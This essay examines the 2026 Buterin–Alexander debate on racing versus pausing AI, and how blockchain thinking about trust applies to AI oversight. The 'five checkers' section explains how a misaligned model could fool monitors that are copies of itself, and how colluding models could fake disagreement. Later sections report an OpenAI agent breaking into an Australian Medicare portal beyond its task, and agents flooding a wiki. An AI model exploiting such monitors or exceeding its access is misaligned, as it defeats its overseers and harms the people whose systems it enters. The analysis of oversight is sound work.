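The sandbox is hard to reconcile with Buterin's sympathy for companies that publish their weights, because splitting a model is pointless once anyone can download it. His essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) may explain this, since its outline includes the question of how he would approach AI safety if he were more confident that superintelligence is coming and more opposed to open weights. The sandbox is probably part of his answer, which would make it a plan for people who think a model is too dangerous to publish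 but don't want one company or country to own it. He says he has only "medium confidence" in anything in the essay.

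## The 2026 dispute over who may be trusted with advanced AI

Buterin's essay was a reply to *Against SURA*, which Alexander had published on LessWrong on 31 October. Both men worry about superintelligent AI and can imagine supporting a worldwide pause. They disagree about what to do if no pause comes, above all about whether a few careful companies deserve help staying ahead of the rest.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

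Alexander uses "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to name a position he sees gaining ground among people worried about AI. On this view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop developing stronger models even if its rivals carry on. Its employees should resign, including those who do alignment research and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home, whatever China does. Alexander complains that this leaves no plan if everyone else keeps racing.

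His own first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Researchers could spend the time on alignment or on ways to raise human intelligence, or people could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is Alexander's fallback if nobody can get a global pause. If two companies that take alignment seriously are two months ahead of a third that doesn't, they train their models to the brink of superintelligence and then stop together. They spend almost all of the two months on alignment research. Just before the third company catches up, they release a superintelligent AI that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this burning the lead. He wants companies to do it as late as possible so that they can do their research on nearly superintelligent AI systems. He admits that the plan is dangerous and that the companies would have to get many subtle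 points right.

Until about 2023, he says, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely, so they prepared for something like Plan C. ChatGPT then got the public's attention, and they put more effort into a pause. He thinks they were right to do so but have now gone too far. Newcomers don't know that anyone took Plan C seriously, and some veterans act as if somebody refuted it long ago. He worries most about proposals that would ruin Plan C as a fallback while barely raising the chance of a pause.

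Whether SURA is a good gamble depends heavily on how hard alignment is. The table illustrates this with invented figures, starting from a 20% chance of a global pause. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | If alignment is fairly likely under Plan C | If alignment is very unlikely under Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with a global pause | 90% | 90% |
| With no pause, but a well-prepared Plan C | 50% | 10% |
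| With no pause, after the careful companies have stopped | 30% | 5% |
| Overall chance of survival if people prepare for both plans | 58% | 26% |
| Chance of a pause that SURA must achieve to do equally well | 47% | 25% |

In the first case SURA would have to more than double the chance of a pause, which is a lot to expect from resignations and press interviews. In the second it would only have to raise the chance from 20% to 25%. People who share the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions. The figures also depend on Alexander's assumption that SURA damages the fallback, which several of his critics dispute.

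### Buterin's reply

Buterin found the essay painful to answer because Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager. He compared Alexander's plan with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, that he called domineering and jingoistic. He found Alexander's tone far wiser but thought the two plans were much the same: powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should build it before anyone else does.

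Buterin's main objection to Plan C uses a test he learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, which is to treat people in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. One of those essays called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for whoever is right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works just as well for bad people. Buterin thinks Plan C fails the test because a lead in AI is useful to any company that has one, whatever its intentions.

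Suppose four laboratories each believe they are the careful one. If only one cuts two months of testing, it gains a two-month lead that it can later use for alignment work. But if all four cut the same amount, nobody gains a lead, and dangerous AI arrives two months sooner with less testing.

Buterin also draws on a dispute among Bitcoin's users in the mid-2010s over how much data each block should hold. Some wanted bigger blocks so that more people could make cheap payments, while others wanted to keep blocks small enough for ordinary users to check the whole record themselves. The two sides split into separate currencies in 2017. Buterin quotes a Chinese podcast that described the quarrel as the deepest kind of tragedy, a collision between two ideals that are both right. He asks whether most human conflicts are like that. If so, someone who is merciless and sure of being right does about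 as much harm as someone who is selfish.

This is close to the reasoning behind a blockchain, which has to work for people who don't agree on who is honest. The argument is less convincing if one laboratory really is much more careful than the others. Everyone could then follow the rule "let the most careful laboratory lead" with good results if they agreed on which one that was, but each laboratory would probably name itself.

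Buterin blames a change in the Bay Area's AI circles from what he calls "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes, he argues that a group that has to protect a lead will tend to favour secrecy and tighter control, and to keep narrowing the coalition it trusts. Decisions would end up with technology executives, their policy advisers and government authorities. People elsewhere would depend on a few firms whose plans for sharing the gains focus on the firms' own country, and would have no enforceable claim to anything.

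He also doubts that the trusted laboratories would trust each other and, according to EconoTimes, questions whether rivals could still cooperate once one had pulled ahead. Each might see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even though all of them said they were protecting the public.

This is a serious problem for Plan C, because the joint pause depends on each company knowing that the other has stopped, and neither could prove that it had. Cryptographic proofs of training are far too slow, and a company can hide a training run by dividing it between sites. The companies could let in each other's inspectors, but they would risk exposing their secrets when those secrets were most valuable. A two-month pause would also leave very little time to notice cheating and respond.

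Buterin presents SURA (leaving and speaking out) as an option rather than a duty for people who think their laboratory's work is too dangerous. He also offers the options of leaving quietly or moving to work that purely benefits society.

### How accurately Buterin describes Plan C

Buterin's summary of Plan C has four steps. EconoTimes, reporting on the essay, describes a rather different plan.

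| | Alexander's text | Buterin's summary | EconoTimes' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the plan applies | If attempts at a global pause fail | The race starts "today" | No condition given |
| What the careful companies do first | Get as far ahead as possible | Race to widen their lead | Seek a decisive lead |
| Who pauses | The careful companies, together | The careful companies, together | Everyone else in the world |
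| How it ends | They release an AI they hope is aligned, just before others catch up | The same | The company in front later shares out the gains |

Buterin accurately describes how Plan C works, but his steps leave out that it is a fallback. Alexander does not tell companies to accelerate now in his definition, but he does say that Plan C benefits if the careful companies are as far ahead as possible, and they can't stay ahead without building stronger models. Buterin's word "race" is therefore a fairly natural inference from Alexander's position. Alexander would say that he wants to end the race but refuses to make the more careful companies drop out first.

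The version in EconoTimes is further from Alexander's text and closer to the strategy that the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) attributes to Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. In that account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use up its lead working on alignment before gambling on a "pivotal act". In AI safety, this usually means a single drastic step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. A company that did this would impose its decision on the world, whereas Alexander's joint pause would not.

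### Ukraine, Twitter and the Mexican militias

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes one section of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. In it, Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he never said that people who try for a fair bargain and fail should then press the better side to surrender.

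He offers four comparisons. He considers both main American parties bad, yet supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would welcome a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate the discussion there.

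Pace, who has long helped to run LessWrong, replies with comparisons of his own. In one, Mexico's government discovers that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow it. A second group of citizens is also arming, planning to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it. In another, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and some well-meaning people build an equally deadly rival, intending to make it safe once everybody has joined.

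These comparisons depend on different assumptions. Ukraine's army is unlikely to destroy Ukraine by winning, but a careful AI company could cause the catastrophe it hopes to prevent, so Alexander's comparison with nuclear weapons fits better than his other three. Pace's Mexican example has the opposite weakness, because it assumes a government that can defeat both groups, while Alexander's fallback is for a world in which no government has managed to stop anybody. Someone who thinks that Washington and Beijing could still halt all the laboratories will find Pace more persuasive.

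### Critics within AI safety

Buterin replied late in the argument. Two days after Alexander's essay appeared, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He granted Alexander's strongest point, that a pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which people survive involve Plan C.

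But he denies that SURA's supporters are wasting that chance. He thinks moderate versions of SURA probably also help Plan C. He argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that each person or group doesn't have to. Some can campaign for a pause while others do alignment research. He also thinks that people who leave major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

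Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a better one:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its small-scale work on new capabilities too.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing a definition with rivals.
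3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
4. It invites other companies and countries to improve the definition and join in.
5. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

A company that did this would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers and its income, so Plan C would still be possible afterwards. Irving doesn't think it would be easier to have each company promise in advance to pause if the others do, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. His fifth step has the same difficulty, though, since the company would have to judge whether its rivals had failed to respond.

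Irving's plan depends a good deal on trusting the company, since the company decides what counts as pausing. Others are less willing to extend that trust. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use up. If so, Plan C would amount to a few weeks of hurried research, however sincere the company may be. CA23 does acknowledge that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

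*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) extends the complaint to the movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Williams argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI, instead of people, decide the future. He wants humanists to lead the effort. These objections have little to do with blockchains. The critics have watched the laboratories up close and worry about particular people and incentives, whereas Buterin's argument would apply to any laboratory, including one he admired.

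### The investors' case against a pause

In politics, people have more often used distrust of powerful institutions to argue against any pause. Andreessen Horowitz, whose cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, hosted Buterin's debate with Verdon, has made this case at length. In his 2023 manifesto, its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent many deaths from disease, accidents and war. In an essay a few months earlier, he borrowed an old comparison to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. Andreessen likened sincere critics of AI to the Baptists and executives who hope for protection from competitors to the bootleggers, and he expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted. The firm's policy staff argue that governments should punish harmful uses of AI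 and leave its development alone.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the eight billion people alive. On these assumptions, and counting only people now living, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen's rejection of a pause is consistent with this calculation because he thinks the danger is close to zero. Someone who puts it at 10% could accept the same death toll and still want the pause, provided that a year would make a real difference to safety.

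The warning about bootleggers applies better to licences than to a pause. A small firm may be unable to afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, which helps its larger competitors. A halt to the largest training runs would first affect the companies that can afford them. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects to a unilateral pause for this reason. He thinks companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more and delaying when something looks risky, but only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped now, he argues, others would catch up and take more risks. He adds that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years.

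People in the cryptocurrency community also worry about enforcement. Whoever enforces a pause must be able to monitor everyone's large computers and switch them off, and that power would be hard to take back. Buterin shares this concern, so he designed a lock that no single government controls. Andreessen Horowitz responds to the same concern by opposing any lock.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have begun to write limits on such power into law. Montana's governor signed the first Right to Compute Act in April 2025. Under the act, any state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. The act also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council,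 which supplies conservative state legislators with draft laws, adopted a similar model bill. In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed adding a right to compute to the state's constitution.

Daniel Zolnikov, the senator who sponsored Montana's act, had also sponsored a 2023 state law that stopped utilities from charging cryptocurrency miners discriminatory rates and protected people who mine at home. The Satoshi Action Fund, a Bitcoin advocacy group, promoted similar bills in several states. Ammon sponsored the New Hampshire law that lets the state's treasurer invest public money in cryptocurrency.

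Supporters argue on principle that if people have a right to write and run encryption software, they should also have a right to the machine that runs it, and to use that machine for an AI model. This argument goes back to the cypherpunks. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed that source code is a form of speech.

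These laws also protect very large businesses, because a data centre uses computing resources for a lawful purpose just as a laptop does. Several Bitcoin mining companies now rent their sites and power connections to AI firms. Core Scientific, for example, signed long contracts in 2024 to host chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. A law that makes it harder for a county to restrict computing benefits these companies financially, whether mining or AI hosting is more profitable.

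The laws would do less to prevent a pause than their name suggests. A state law can't override a valid federal one, so Montana couldn't block a national limit on training or a national requirement to put locks on chips. The laws would affect state and local rules. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but "narrowly tailored" would be harder to satisfy. A rule against particular dangerous training runs might survive, but one that switched off every industrial AI chip, as Buterin's soft pause does, would probably be too broad. A state might also be unable to act early, before anyone could show the danger in court.

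### Campaign money

Cryptocurrency companies showed in 2024 how an industry could influence legislators who had never thought much about it. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz were the main funders of Fairshake, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of the industry, who lost. They also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Most of the advertisements focused on whatever might sway local voters and didn't mention cryptocurrency.

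It is hard to know how many votes this changed, and Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump won easily. The warning to other politicians may matter more, because a member of Congress who cares only mildly about cryptocurrency has little to gain by opposing it and could face millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

Leading the Future, the AI group whose spending often overlaps with Fairshake's, copied this model. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, also advises Fairshake. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

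Supporters of regulation have responded with political donations of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation may well reflect the convictions of Anthropic's staff, but the company is also spending money to promote rules that its competitors would have to follow.

This political spending has little to do with minimizing trust. A handful of donors decide how to use the money, and voters who see an advertisement about the cost of living can't easily tell that an AI investor paid for it. Buterin criticized the Future of Life Institute for relying on politics backed by large pools of money, but his own industry had used the same method on a much larger scale.

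### Conviction and self-interest

Buterin had already objected to part of this in July 2024, when he urged cryptocurrency supporters not to choose politicians just for being "pro-crypto". He argued that a politician might like the coins but not care about privacy or free communication. He suggested looking up what they had said about cryptocurrency five years earlier, before supporting it brought in donations.

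Alexander uses a similar test to defend the AI companies' warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he points out that the leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. In 2016, for example, five years before Anthropic began, Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

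This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence about the remedies they propose, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rule that best suits the company.

The same caution applies to the other side. Zolnikov easily passes Buterin's test, since in 2013 he sponsored a Montana law that made police get a warrant before tracking people's phones. His conviction seems real, though mining companies also profit from it. Andreessen praised rapid technological progress for many years before the current AI boom, though his firm now has a great deal of money invested in it. Decker's essay opens with an advertisement for its sponsor Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. He promises that his views are independent, and the sponsorship doesn't weaken his argument about leads.

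Supporters of SURA who work in the laboratories would have to give up more than supporters of any of these positions, because they would lose well-paid jobs and possibly valuable shares, both of which they could keep under Plan C. That gives employees a reason to examine their motives before accepting Alexander's argument, but whether they should stay in their jobs depends on how likely a pause is and how hard alignment turns out to be.

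## How the two communities differ on trust, adversaries and accountability

Whether Alexander's Plan C sounds sensible depends partly on how much one trusts a few AI companies. Blockchain designers usually start out trusting companies less than people in mainstream AI safety do. They are also used to a different kind of opponent and have different ideas about what should happen to someone who causes harm. The table gives each side's typical position, though many people hold a mixture. Buterin, for example, would use courts and international bodies as well as code.

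| Question | Protocol designers | Mainstream AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What do people rely on? | Open code, and enough strangers who don't collude | Companies, evaluators and governments that do their jobs |
| Who is the adversary? | Anonymous people who want money | A model with unknown aims, people who misuse it, and careless companies |
| What limits the adversary? | Controlling only a minority of the computing power or deposits | Tests, monitoring and restricted access |
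| What counts as an offence? | Something a computer can prove | Something people have to judge |
| What happens to the offender? | Loses a deposit | Faces lawsuits, fines or prison |
| What can unhappy people do? | Leave, or copy the software and start again | Complain, sue or vote |

### Fear of anarchy and fear of tyranny

In 2024 Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to Buterin that much of the public argument about AI was ostensibly about whether it might escape human control but really about authority. In his view, people who fear tyranny most will hate any plan that needs a central body to control computing power, and may then resist the arguments for it, while people who fear anarchy more can accept such a body as the lesser evil. Buterin agreed.

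Wiblin and Buterin gave similar estimates of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, around 10% and 8% or 9% respectively, but Wiblin was more willing to accept some centralization. He thought this was because he had grown up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, where the authorities made mistakes but mostly meant well. Buterin attributed his own view to coming from "Mother Russia".

Wiblin's theory is useful, but its term "authority" covers both companies and governments, which people may trust to different degrees. Many people who want AI companies to stop immediately deeply distrust those companies, yet would let governments enforce a pause. Andreessen is comfortable with companies but wary of governments, while Buterin distrusts both. Buterin also suggested that people tend to put their hopes in people like themselves, so law professors look to policymakers and programmers look to software,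 though he admitted that he based this on only a few academics.

He argued that distrust of authority extends beyond libertarians. Many people might accept their own government controlling the most powerful AI, he said, but far fewer would accept a major government chosen at random, since it might be America's, Russia's or China's. He said the same fear helps explain why many countries ban some American technology.

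Buterin worried mainly about what would happen to the machinery for enforcing a pause. Stopping everyone from building something worth trillions of dollars would take powers close to those of a world government, and every political faction would then try to capture them. Someone might use them, for example, to ban the research he supports on making humans more intelligent. Nuclear inspections are also intrusive, but they have stayed narrow because it is fairly clear what counts as a nuclear weapon. AI has no equally clear boundary. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware from regulation, as he does with his chip lock, and define AI safety as narrowly as possible. Wiblin replied that nearly everyone in the debate would regard a wider ban as an unwanted side effect. That is probably true of the people now in the debate, but others might be in charge later.

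In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong post, a writer on alignment describes how the interview changed their view of the danger of tyranny. The writer had dismissed it because humans wouldn't control a very powerful AI anyway, and because centralized power seemed fairly safe to someone from the West. The writer now doubts both reasons. Developers may find it easier, and more tempting, to build an AI that follows their own instructions than one that serves everybody's values, and governments will probably take charge of such an AI before it becomes superintelligent. Solving the technical problem could then give a dictator permanent power, and the people who fight hardest for power are often the worst people to hold it.

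Even so, the writer prefers to put an obedient AI in trustworthy hands. One suggestion, which the writer calls extremely vague, is an international body whose members are chosen for intelligence and incorruptible character. A protocol designer would ask what happens if someone corrupts them. The two communities can therefore agree that tyranny is a serious risk and still disagree about what to do.

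### What "trustless" systems still ask of people

*Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) distinguishes trust from confidence. Trusting somebody means relying on them even though you know they could let you down, as when you buy a used car on the seller's word. Confidence comes from experience or evidence, and a confident person barely notices the risk. People who trusted the wrong person partly blame themselves, while people whose confidence proved misplaced blame somebody else.

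De Filippi and colleagues argue that a blockchain replaces trust with confidence where it can. Anyone who understands Bitcoin's rules can predict how many new coins the next block will create without knowing who will mine it. But this confidence depends on four groups of people. The largest mining pools and exchanges could abuse their position. In September 2019, three mining pools controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power, and two controlled nearly half of Ethereum's. A few core developers decide which changes go into the software. Coin holders can push for changes that suit them, and regulators can make a network easier or harder to use. De Filippi and colleagues therefore consider the word "trustless" largely misleading.

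In 2013, two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed and the network split into two conflicting records. The largest mining pools agreed to go back to the older version, which ended the split. In effect, they carried out the majority attack that Nakamoto had warned about, but for everybody's benefit. Users had to rely on a handful of people being well-meaning and able to reach each other quickly.

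De Filippi and colleagues argue that the better people can predict a program's output from its code, the less they need to trust its developers. Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and look at its billions of weights, but nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Publishing the weights lets more people test the model, but everyone else still has to trust the testers.

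Mainstream AI safety tries to make that trust easier to give. De Filippi and colleagues note that patients can trust a doctor they have never met because they have confidence in the system that licenses doctors. AI evaluators have no comparable system yet, and most have had only a few years to earn a reputation.

### Opponents who collude

Protocol designers don't need to know which participants are dishonest, as long as too many of them don't work together. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that economists' most underrated mistake is to assume that people don't collude. His example was quadratic funding, which divides a pot of money among public projects and favours those with many supporters. If two people give *a* and *b* dollars to a project, the pot adds 2√(*ab*), so two gifts of $1 attract $2. But two people who each give a billion dollars to a project they secretly own can claim almost the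 entire pot, then take their own money back.

Buterin's fix was to cap what the pot pays for each pair of supporters. With a $2 cap, someone with ten fake accounts has 45 pairs and can take at most $90, while someone with a hundred has 4,950 pairs and can take up to $9,900. The organizers still can't tell who is cheating, but they know the most they can lose to an attacker with a given number of accounts. Buterin would like the design of such limits to become an academic discipline.

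Alignment researchers can rarely assume that misaligned agents will be a minority. If a company runs ten thousand copies of a misaligned model, all ten thousand are misaligned.

### Five checkers or five copies

Suppose five checkers review an AI agent's plans and the majority decides. Each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to be wrong together, which has a probability of

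10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or just under 1%. Now suppose the checkers are five copies of one model that always make the same mistakes. When one is wrong they all are, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, nearly twelve times as often. The company is paying for five checkers and getting one.

Real checkers would usually fall somewhere in between. If half of each checker's mistakes come from blind spots that all five share, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding more checkers of the same kind would never bring the error rate below 5%.

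These figures assume that the checkers' mistakes are accidental. A model trying to get a harmful plan approved would look for plans that the checkers get wrong. It would have to fool three of five independent checkers, each for a different reason, but only one if the five were copies of each other. If they were also copies of the model itself, it would already have a good deal of information about how they reason.

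Shared flaws similarly break the fault-tolerance rules that blockchains rely on. A network of a hundred auditors can tolerate 33 faulty ones. But if the auditors use only three AI models between them, at least 34 must be using the same one. A single flaw in that model could put the network over the limit, so the number of auditors is a poor measure of the network's safety.

Protocol designers know about this problem from their own software, which is why Ethereum's developers worked to stop one program from running most of the network. They may also have a partial remedy. Buterin explained in the interview how Community Notes, the correction system on X, separates good notes from partisan ones. The system estimates a helpfulness and a political leaning for each note, and a general friendliness and a political leaning for each user. A simplified version predicts each vote as

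helpfulness + friendliness + (note's leaning × user's leaning).

If two users have leanings of −1 and +1 and no particular friendliness, a purely partisan note with a leaning of +1 gets −1 from the first user and +1 from the second. A helpful note with no leaning gets +1 from both. The system finds the values of leaning, friendliness and helpfulness that best fit all the votes, then shows the notes with high helpfulness, so agreement between people who usually disagree counts for more.

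A company could similarly give little weight to agreement between AI checkers that nearly always agree, so that five copies of one model don't count as five opinions. However, two excellent checkers also nearly always agree, because both are usually right. The company would need to measure how often the checkers make the same mistakes, which requires knowing the right answers. Colluding models could also disagree about harmless plans in order to look independent.

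### Leaving and suing

A blockchain protects its users against people who misbehave in two main ways. It can take the offenders' deposits, and dissatisfied users can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. Exit is unusually powerful on a blockchain because users can copy the software and the whole record and carry on under other rules, as those who rejected the rescue of The DAO did. That possibility gives developers a good reason to listen to users.

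Being able to leave a service protects people much less against AI. A patient whose records are in a government database isn't a customer of the company whose agent breaks into it, so the patient has no service to leave. People who stop using a company's products are no safer if the company then loses control of a dangerous model.

Mainstream AI safety relies more on audits to establish what happened and on the law to hold someone liable. Courts can ask why a person acted as they did, punish conduct that nobody listed in advance, and order a company to hand over documents. But they are slow, and they need a defendant, which they lack when an agent has no owner. A smart contract can confiscate a deposit within seconds, but only for an offence its code can detect. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of how each approach works in real incidents.

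### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament at a senator's request.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from another agency, then found that the portal's public interface would carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

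OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

Most of the cryptographic tools would have missed the break-in. A proof of what the model computed would only have confirmed that it ran correctly. If OpenAI had published a daily hash of its agents' logs, outsiders could have checked later that nobody had altered them, but the problem was that nobody had noticed what the logs contained. A smart contract could not have detected the break-in, so it would not have seized any deposit. Auditors who had to approve sensitive actions might have stopped the agent if they had realized it was sending commands to a server,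 but OpenAI could have run the same check itself.

Buterin's emphasis on defence is more useful here. Anyone could have exploited the flaw in the portal, and a thorough check of its software might have allowed the flaw to be fixed before the agent arrived.

In September, public records also exposed a different incident, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Like a blockchain, the wiki kept a record that strangers could read and OpenAI didn't control. This is good evidence for the cryptocurrency community's view that outsiders should be able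 to check for themselves, although the researchers could do so only because the agents had left traces somewhere public.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying there was not yet "a clear standard" for reporting such incidents. A government can create one, and on 10 November Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. These include considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time and options for a new "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator.

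If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of noting it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. The law couldn't have made OpenAI notice the breach earlier, although the threat of a penalty might have made it look harder. The government did not release the review's findings, so Australians partly have to trust its account of how well its agencies performed. They can check some of that account against the emails released to parliament, which no protocol would have forced anyone to release.

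### METR's redacted evidence

Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, use internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

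Readers therefore get the conclusion without most of the best reasons for it. They have to trust METR's judgement and trust that Anthropic hid no more than it needed to. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a method that speeds up research would help any rival that learned of it. But a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such a method secret.

Cryptography could help a little. METR could publish a hash of each redacted passage, mixed with random data so that nobody could identify a short passage by guessing. If Anthropic released the passages in two years, anyone could confirm that they were the ones METR had relied on. This would take almost no effort. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that an estimate was calculated from a fixed set of hidden figures using a published formula. Neither method would show that the figures were complete or that METR had measured the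 right thing, and evaluators can't put most of their judgement into a formula.

METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's access let it catch this, which a proof would probably have missed. A proof can confirm a company's arithmetic, but somebody has to know the company fairly well to see that its report gives the wrong impression.

The weakness of this arrangement is that METR needed Anthropic's permission to do the work. Giving a second evaluator the same access would spread the trust without publishing any secrets. The second evaluator would add much less if its staff, methods and funders were similar to METR's, for the same reason that five copies of a model are little better than one.

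### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open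 disagreement about safety. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain exactly what the three had done wrong.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and code couldn't settle the dispute, because it is about what the researchers' jobs allowed them to share. A smart contract could hold a fund for dismissed whistleblowers, but somebody would still have to decide who deserved the money.

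Zupass, a tool that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, might help other employees. The research group 0xPARC built it for Zuzalu, and it uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people show that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. People at an Ethereum gathering could use it to prove that they had a right to enter a shared workspace. A researcher could use it to prove to METR that a warning came from somebody on OpenAI's safety staff. This would require a reliable list of the staff's public keys, which OpenAI might not want to provide. It would also hide only the sender's name, so if just five people had seen the document, OpenAI could probably work out who had sent it. The tool would also protect an employee who leaked a dangerous discovery. It would not have helped Korbak, who says he was dealing with METR as part of his work.

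The usual institutional protections didn't obviously work either. The three wrote to OpenAI's own safety oversight groups, which may find it hard to judge a complaint against the company they belong to. A court could order OpenAI to produce the messages, but a lawsuit might take years, and colleagues would have to decide whether to speak up long before it ended. Clear rules agreed beforehand would help more. OpenAI and METR could have written down what staff may share and promised that nobody would lose their job for sharing it. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators an employee's level of access would go further, because the evaluators could read the documents themselves and would depend less on which employees dared to talk to them.
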